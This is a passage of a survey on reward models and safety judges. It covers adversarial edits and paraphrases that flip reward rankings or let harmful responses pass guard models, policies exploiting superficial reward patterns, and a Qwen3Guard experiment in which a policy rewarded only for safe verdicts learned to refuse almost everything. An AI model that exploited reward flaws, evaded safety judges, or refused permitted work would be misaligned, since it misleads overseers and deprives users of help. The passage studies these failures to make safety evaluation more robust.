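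Crome raised the average RewardBench accuracy of scalar reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 79.1% to 85.5%, and their safety accuracy from 69.3% to 84.1%. On Chat Hard, however, Crome scored 65.8%, below the 69.2% of RRM, an earlier method that adds unrelated responses to the training data.

The improvement in steadiness was smaller. In the version that compares two responses directly, Crome's average accuracy was a relative 19.8% lower on the reWordBench edits than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. Much of Crome's advantage on edited text therefore came from its higher accuracy on the original text.

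The researchers also had Crome and a standard reward model each pick from the same policy's responses, and GPT-4 judged which pick was better. Crome's pick won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% with four responses per prompt, and won 45% and lost 22% with 32. Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties throughout. Its lead grew only because there were fewer ties, so the results don't show that Crome becomes more useful when there are more responses to choose from.

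Both kinds of pair seem necessary. A model trained without ties did worse on both RewardBench and reWordBench than every version trained with them. Using paraphrases as ties also helped, but unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. The paper's explanation is that a paraphrase may unintentionally change the qualities that matter, which fits the toy calculation above.

### REFORM: training on a model's own mistakes

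Crome creates the same kinds of pairs for any reward model, but each reward model has its own weaknesses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to find them. REFORM looks for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores.

To find an underrated good response, REFORM starts with a policy that usually writes good ones. At each step the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method picks the token $t$ that minimises

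$$r(x, y_{<t}, t) - \alpha \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The first term leads the search towards low scores and the second keeps the text fluent. (The paper's formula adds the second term, which would favour unlikely tokens.) To find overrated bad responses, the method uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and looks for high scores instead.

The search covers the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margins. REFORM keeps a new response only if the model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair. It adds these responses to the training data with the correct label and trains a new reward model. This made the training sets about 10% larger, whereas RRM made them eight times as large.

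The researchers tested the new models on responses with added padding, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled harmful words, or harmful words in capital letters. On average, the new models lost less accuracy than a standard model or RRM, although capital letters had slightly more effect than before. On unedited text, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, too few to establish that the new models are less accurate on unedited text.

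Gemini rated policies trained with the new reward model about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful. But the method assumes that the policy writes good or bad responses as intended, and only language models checked this, on a sample of responses. If some of the supposedly good responses are bad, retraining will teach the reward model to prefer them. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human labels for the new responses. They don't claim that the resulting model is robust to every paraphrase.

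### DynaCF: learning less from fragile pairs

A reward model can also become steadier by learning less from pairs in which its preference depends on superficial features. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to create variants of each chosen response with different formatting, tone or length but the same main content. During training, they check how much each variant changes the margin $m_i$. If $m_{i,k}$ is the margin with variant $k$, and there are $K_i$ variants, the sensitivity of pair $i$ is

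$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k}|m_i - m_{i,k}| + \mu \times (\text{share of variants with } m_{i,k} < 0)$$

and the pair's Bradley-Terry loss is multiplied by

$$w_i = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s_i)$$

If the variants change the margin by 0.4 on average and none has a negative margin, the pair keeps 60% of its weight. An average change of 0.9 or more reduces the weight to the minimum of 10%. The variants are never used as training examples, so one that accidentally changes the meaning can reduce a pair's weight but can't train the reward model to give the same score to texts that deserve different ones.

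The researchers trained models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Weights fixed before training | 88.7% | 72.1% | 38.5% |
| Weights updated during training | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

The gain of 3.8 points on Normal pairs, where style gives no advantage, suggests that the model became more sensitive to content as well as less sensitive to style. The accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 49.8% to 54.4% on Hard pairs but by only 1.4 points on Normal pairs. About half of the smaller model's overall gain came from safety pairs, which compare answers with refusals.

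Weights calculated before training did more harm than good because the model had not yet learned which superficial features to rely on.

Part of DynaCF's improvement may also come from giving less weight to mislabeled pairs. A variant counts against a pair whenever it scores below the rejected response, even if the original chosen response did too. The method therefore reduces the weight of many pairs that the model ranks wrongly, including some with incorrect labels. The study didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show whether the new scores lead to better responses.

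### Adversarial training and its effect on RLHF

Adversarial training exposes a model to edits designed to fool it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several versions of it and tested whether they improve RLHF. For most types of edit, they added a penalty that applies only when the edited text $\tilde y$ scores higher than the original:

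$$w\,\max\big(0,\ r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

This penalty allows the score to fall when an edit makes a response worse, unlike the penalty on paraphrases. The combined method applies it to typos, misplaced words, token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, and inserted sentences. The method also trains the model with small changes to the numbers that represent each token.

The researchers tested reward models with 3 billion parameters by editing each rejected response until it scored higher than the chosen one, for up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and counted any rise in its score as a success. The table gives the success rates.

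| Training | Typos and misplaced words | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on paraphrases gave little protection. Combined training helped much more, except against plausible word swaps. There, it mainly raised the average number of steps needed from 49 to 83. As with other searches, the high success rates don't measure how often an ordinary edit would flip a ranking. Some of the word swaps may also have justified a higher score by improving a rejected response, for example by replacing a wrong fact with the right one.

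The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B policies with either standard or adversarially trained reward models. Policies trained with the adversarially trained reward models drifted less from their starting point. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared the policies' responses to 1,774 prompts. With a weak penalty on drift, it preferred the policy trained with the adversarially trained reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the standard reward model in 42.6%. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant, but the test only accounts for variation between prompts, so repeating the training could give a different result.

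A more intensive version of adversarial training produced a reward model that fitted ordinary preference data slightly worse than the standard one. Policies trained with it still beat those trained with the standard model by about the same amount. This suggests that steadier scores have a benefit that accuracy on unedited pairs doesn't measure.

In this experiment, RLHF with the standard reward model still improved the policy, but the model's less stable scores reduced the benefit. With the weak penalty, the judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the original Llama model by 55.5% to 39.2%, compared with 57.5% to 38.4% when the policy was trained with the adversarially trained reward model.

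## Can a reward model be trusted as a safety judge?

A reward model can help rank responses by safety, but its score alone is a poor basis for deciding whether a response is safe enough to show a user. Several laboratories now use guard models or LLM judges to make this decision. These models' verdicts have a clearer meaning than a scalar score, but small edits can still change them, and different judges often miss the same harmful responses.

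### Five jobs for a safety score

How much an error matters depends on what developers do with the score:

| Job | Most damaging failure | Are relative scores enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Harmful responses that score too highly, because the policy learns to write more of them | Yes, unless the reward also contains fixed penalties |
| Choice among candidates | A harmful candidate that outscores the safe ones | Yes, if at least one candidate is safe |
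| Data filter | Errors that affect a whole kind of text | Only for choosing between responses to one prompt |
| Pass-or-block threshold | Harmful responses that score above the threshold | No |
| Evaluation of finished models | A reaction to one model's style | For comparing two models, but not for saying how often either is unsafe |

A relative score can't show that every candidate is harmful. If every sampled response to a request for bomb-making instructions complies, best-of-n still returns one of them. Choosing among several candidates is also harder than comparing two. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists harmlessness results for eight scalar reward models from 2024. They ranked 55% to 80% of pairs correctly but picked the best of several candidates only 35% to 67% of the time.

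Reward scores have no common zero across prompts, which is a problem for a data filter because it usually compares responses to different prompts. Even when a judge gives absolute answers, a stricter filter makes fewer mistakes in what it keeps but misses more of what it should keep. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to keep only paraphrases with the same meaning as the original. They tested this filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When the model classified two sentences as equivalent, it was right 64% of the time, and it found 57% of the equivalent pairs. When they accepted only verdicts with at least 98% confidence, the model was right 92% of the time but found only 7% of the equivalent pairs. A developer who filters harmful text out of training data has to make the same trade-off.

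When a reward model is used to compare finished models, scoring errors unrelated to which model wrote a response tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But if the reward model overrates a habit of one model, such as frequent apologies, that model can look safer than it is, however many comparisons are made.

### What laboratories use now

Recent technical reports show LLM judges replacing scalar reward models as the training signal for open-ended tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models and has the language model in training grade the responses using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model, partly on synthetic safety data. Its report cites research suggesting that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. NVIDIA also used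 a generative reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). The generative reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each response with a fixed reference and outputs its confidence that the response would win.

*GLM-5* (2026) still uses scalar reward models, alongside fixed rules and generative reward models. According to the paper, scalar models give consistent signals and make training efficient, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in their scores, while generative models are harder to exploit but noisier. Grading one research report against a full rubric with a large language model can take dozens of calls, so the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) trains a smaller judge for the task.

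Training a policy with a generative reward model can still make the policy worse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with 4-billion-parameter judges and rated the results with a separate gold judge. One policy, trained with a judge that reasons before answering, reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained for the same length of time with an off-the-shelf version of the judge. The paper also found that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test didn't necessarily produce the best policy.

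For moderation, OpenAI uses classifiers that apply a written policy. Its open model gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and a text as input and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that this lets OpenAI change its rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. But according to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every piece of content would take too much computation. OpenAI therefore runs smaller, faster classifiers first.

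Developers measure the safety of finished models against a policy instead of a preference score. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports how often the model avoids output that OpenAI's policies disallow when it runs without the filters that surround it in use. The test cases are deliberately difficult, so the error rates don't describe ordinary traffic. Documents like OpenAI's mostly describe training and evaluation, so it is harder to establish from them what developers do in best-of-n selection and data filtering.

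### A guard model and a reward model together

An experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows why developers might still want a scalar score next to a guard model. The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on harmful prompts in two ways. One policy earned a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard called its response safe and 0 otherwise. The other also learned from WorldPM, a scalar reward model for helpfulness. If $h(x,y)$ is WorldPM's score, the second reward was

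$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ h(x,y)) & \text{if the response is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ h(x,y)) & \text{if it is a refusal} \\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To avoid grading the policies with the model that had trained them, the team used a large language model, Qwen3-235B, and another guard model, WildGuard. These are the results without a reasoning step:

| Training | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals |
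|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard verdict only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Guard verdict and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

When the guard model's verdict was the only reward, the policy learned to refuse almost everything. Adding the scalar reward model's helpfulness score solved this, so such a model can contribute to safety training without deciding what is safe. In evaluation, Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of the resulting policy's responses as unsafe, while WildGuard classified only 1.9% as unsafe. WildGuard's figure may be lower partly because it makes some of the same errors as the guard model used in training.

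The formula also mixes relative scores with fixed penalties. If WorldPM scored every response to some prompt below −10, the minimum would equal $h(x,y)$ and an unsafe response would receive no penalty. Developers using such a formula need to check that ordinary scores stay well above the penalties for all kinds of prompts.

### How apologies sway LLM judges

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether LLM judges compare the safety of responses or react to words that often accompany safe ones. They used 11 judges from five model families and 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, they added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before a response that still answered the harmful request.

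In their first test, each judge compared a response with a copy that had the addition. The correct verdict is a tie. The result is the share of comparisons the copy won minus the share it lost, so zero means no bias. In the second test, the judges compared responses from two models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses. They also swapped the order of the two responses. In the last column, a positive number means the judge favoured the response shown first.

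| Judge | Apology added to a copy | Change in win rate from apologies | Change in win rate from order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

The first test exaggerates the problem, because the two responses differ only in the apology. The second is closer to a real evaluation, although few models would apologise in every response. If a fifth of a model's responses began with an apology, GPT-4o's shift of 13 points would shrink to about 3, which could still reverse a close comparison between two models.

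Other additions mattered less. Rewriting a response to make it longer changed win rates by no more than 2 points, and ending with an offer of further help had a similarly small effect. A false citation lowered the win rate by up to 8 points and never raised it. Several judges also gave inconsistent verdicts. When the researchers repeated the test with settings meant to remove randomness, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. These changes mostly cancelled out, so overall win rates moved by less than a point.

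The judges matched the majority of three human annotators in 62% to 71% of cases, and in fewer than 60% of cases about self-harm. Larger judges generally agreed with people more often but weren't consistently less sensitive to the additions, so measuring agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for testing edits directly.

All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that, among eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the responses were reordered (correlation −0.96). The result comes from one dataset, and even the stronger judges still showed some bias.

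### Guard models under paraphrase

The wording of a response can change a guard model's label, though order can't, because guard models don't compare two responses. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. They had Qwen 1.5 4B write several paraphrases of each response and counted a flip if at least one changed the guard model's label.

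The table shows flips separately for responses that the guard model originally scored as clearly unsafe (a safety probability of at most 25%) and clearly safe (at least 75%). The last column gives accuracy on the human-labelled BeaverTails dataset before and after the paper's proposed training method.

| Guard model | Flips from clearly unsafe | Flips from clearly safe | Accuracy before and after training |
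|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 0.25% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 0.80% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 0.06% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 0.77% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 0.58% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 0.49% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Flips from unsafe to safe were far more common than the reverse, and they matter most for a filter that blocks harmful responses. But the rates probably overstate the problem, because each response had several chances to flip. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that few responses were clearly unsafe to begin with.

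Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. One text says that people with mental disabilities "should be secluded from society", and its paraphrase recommends separating them "for their own protection". Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.26 to 0.87. Both texts are offensive, but the paraphrase is milder, so some rise is defensible. It is much harder to justify the rise from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access".

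To make the guard models steadier, Pinneri and Louizos trained them to give every paraphrase in a set the same score. The obvious target is the average, but training on averages pushed scores up until some models no longer called anything clearly unsafe, and accuracy fell slightly. The researchers therefore chose the target according to the spread of the scores:

- If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile.
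- If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th percentile.

For example, scores of 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.90 average 0.34, but the new target is 0.20 because the single high score has no influence. The second rule is riskier, because a paraphrase with an unusually low score might really be more harmful than the others.

The method cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%, depending on the model, and raised accuracy for five of the six models. The average gives equal weight to clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe responses, regardless of how many there are of each. On paraphrases in unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, clearly unsafe responses flipped less often for all six models, but clearly safe responses flipped more often for three. A guard model trained this way might therefore block more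 harmless responses in unusual styles.

### A steady judge with a blind spot

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studies a judge, Jev, that is hard to sway but still makes confident mistakes. Jev is a commercial model that answers a fixed question, here whether a response is harmful, with a probability instead of text. If $p$ is the probability of harm, Jev's confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. The researchers accepted verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.93 and could send the rest to a stronger LLM judge. A harmful response that Jev passes with high confidence never reaches the stronger judge, and the researchers call this a confident miss.

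On WildGuardTest, a set of responses with human labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses. Lee and colleagues compared it with two guard models, setting each one's threshold so that it would also send 19.4% of responses to the stronger judge:

| Judge | Harmful responses confidently passed | Harmless responses confidently flagged | Misses shared with Jev | Expected if misses were independent |
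|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 (11.2%) | 0 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 (10.9%) | 4 | 15 | 3.3 |
| WildGuard | 33 (12.4%) | 1 | 16 | 3.7 |

This problem barely shows in Jev's overall accuracy. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 of the 1,609 responses, and it was right about 97.7% of the time on those. But all 30 of its confident errors were on harmful responses, which make up only a sixth of the set. Its probabilities were also well calibrated on average. A judge can therefore be calibrated, with scores that have an absolute meaning, and still miss one harmful response in nine.

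Added claims rarely changed Jev's verdicts. The researchers took harmful responses and appended sentences that expressed an opinion, cited an authority or claimed that the text was safe. At most 1.7% of verdicts changed, and none of the confident ones did. The question given to Jev includes an instruction to ignore any claims a response makes about its own safety, which may have helped. The test didn't cover paraphrases, and its results aren't directly comparable with those of the apology test, in which judges had to choose between two responses.

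Lee and colleagues also used Jev to train policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters, rewarding each response to a harmful prompt with $1-p$. They measured the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe. This percentage fell in all 11 training runs, significantly in seven, and in one run it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. These responses made up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses in most runs, but only because training removed the other harmful responses faster.

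When the researchers turned Jev's probability into a pass or fail, the same measure instead rose in both runs, from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. With only two possible rewards, all eight responses to a harmful prompt earned the same reward in 92% of cases, so the policy could learn nothing from them. In the corresponding runs with probabilities, all eight rewards matched in 70% to 75% of cases. A graded score is therefore better suited to training than a yes-or-no verdict, even when both come from the same judge.

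Many apparent misses may not be clear cases of harm. Two annotators read 60 late responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful". The annotators often disagreed, and in the whole audit they never agreed that a confident miss was harmful.

### How many harmful responses get through?

Suppose a service produces 10,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and Jev misses harmful responses at the same rate as in WildGuardTest (30 misses in 267). About 11 harmful responses would then pass without further checks. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 8.0% to 15.6%, so the number could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 16. The stronger judge may also miss some of the uncertain cases.

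If the system blocked the other 89 harmful responses and passed all 9,900 harmless ones, about 99.9% of what users saw would be safe. Someone who checked a random sample of 100 passed responses would probably find no harmful ones. Developers need a sample of harmful responses to measure the miss rate, and the result will depend on how closely the sample resembles the harmful responses their own users encounter.

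A stricter threshold reduces confident misses but costs more to run, because more responses go to the stronger judge. When Lee and colleagues raised the required confidence to 0.99, confident misses fell to 1.9%, or about two in this example, while the share of responses sent to the stronger judge rose from 19.4% to 63%.

### Why a second judge helps less than expected

A developer could instead run WildGuard on everything that Jev passes. WildGuard confidently missed 12.4% of harmful responses, so if the two judges made independent errors, both would miss

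$$100 \times 0.112 \times 0.124 \approx 1.4$$

of the 100 harmful responses. In the study, WildGuard shared 16 of Jev's 30 misses, so the number is closer to

$$100 \times 0.112 \times \frac{16}{30} \approx 6$$

The second judge therefore roughly halves the number of confident misses, when independence would have cut it by almost 90%. In general, if two judges have miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss is

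$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is about 0.44.

Wrong human labels could explain part of this overlap, because every good judge would "miss" a harmless response that the dataset calls harmful. Suppose ten of the shared misses were really harmless. Jev would then have missed 20 of 257 harmful responses and WildGuard 23, with six missed by both. That is still more than three times the 1.8 expected if the two judges' misses were independent.

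Adding more judges runs into the same limit. If $n$ judges are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their votes are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With $\rho$ at 0.44, nine judges are worth 2.0, and no number of judges could be worth more than 2.3. This is close to what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found for a panel of nine LLM judges, whose votes carried as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones. Its best single judge did better than the majority of the panel.

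Asking one model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 models on one benchmark. Combining different model families under the same instructions didn't make their errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are especially likely to make the same mistakes if they come from the same developer, share an architecture, or are individually more accurate. Replacing a weak second judge with a stronger one may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that both judges share.

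Stronger judges also repeated most of Jev's confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases, mostly outside safety, in which Jev was confident and wrong. The median verdict of three stronger LLM judges repeated Jev's error in 82 of them. In the safety study by Lee and colleagues, the human audit identified ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Ten disputed cases are weak evidence about frontier models, but they give no reason to assume that a more capable judge would catch what Jev misses.

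Choosing judges with opposite biases seems more promising. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two favoured answers in opposite positions. The majority vote was steadier than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. The researchers picked these judges using results from the same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new data.

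A judge can also learn shared errors from its training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a generative reward model on the median of scores from several frontier models. The median removes an error made by only one model, but if most of the models make the same mistake, the reward model learns it.

### What to check before use

There is a good case for using automated scores in safety work. People can't read every response in a training run, and Lee and colleagues spent only about $2 on calls to Jev for a run that used its probability reward. Training with that reward and an added one for helpfulness lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 28.7% to between 1.7% and 3.3%. Scalar reward models are similarly cheap, and the best ones do well on benchmarks that test whether they can tell refusals from harmful answers.

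The case for limiting reliance on a reward model is strongest when its score alone decides whether a response reaches the user. Scalar reward scores have no zero point shared across prompts, and whether the model scores a harmful response above a safe one can depend on a jailbreak in the prompt. Guard models and calibrated judges avoid the first problem but still miss some harmful responses. A sensible approach is to apply the safety policy with a guard model or LLM judge, then use the reward model to choose among the responses that pass.

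When a reward model supplies the training signal for safety, developers should use a graded score and track harmful responses with at least two judges that play no part in the reward. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, WildGuard supplied the reward. The rate of harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed barely changed when Qwen3Guard was the judge, but with gpt-oss-120b as the judge it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run. Testing the policy at several points in training also helps. In another run, the attack success rate was 73% after 100 steps, 1.7% after 200 and 7.7% after 300, so the result of a single test would have depended heavily on when it was run.

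A useful test includes several candidate responses to each prompt and edits only one of them at a time. The highest-scoring response needs a separate safety check in case every candidate is harmful.

When a reward model filters training data, people should read samples of both the removed and the retained text, grouped by topic. The samples should include texts that quote offensive language to explain it, because removing these would leave a model trained on the data with fewer examples of how to discuss abuse.

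When a reward model's score decides whether a response is passed or blocked, developers need to report how often it passes harmful responses separately from how often it blocks harmless ones. To show with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than 1% of harmful responses, a test needs about 300 harmful responses, all of them blocked. Testing paraphrases of those responses then shows how easily the same content could get through in different words.

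When comparing finished models, the evaluator should judge each pair of responses in both orders and more than once. Adding or removing apologies in one model's responses shows how much of its lead depends on style. The evaluator should differ from the judge used in training, and human labels on a sample can reveal errors that the two judges share.

These checks apply only to the version of a judge that was tested. When Jev's developer released an update, Lee and colleagues scored their 4,324 test responses again, at a cost of 14 cents. The new version agreed with the old one on at least 98% of responses in each dataset, and it still confidently passed 29 of the 267 harmful responses in WildGuardTest.
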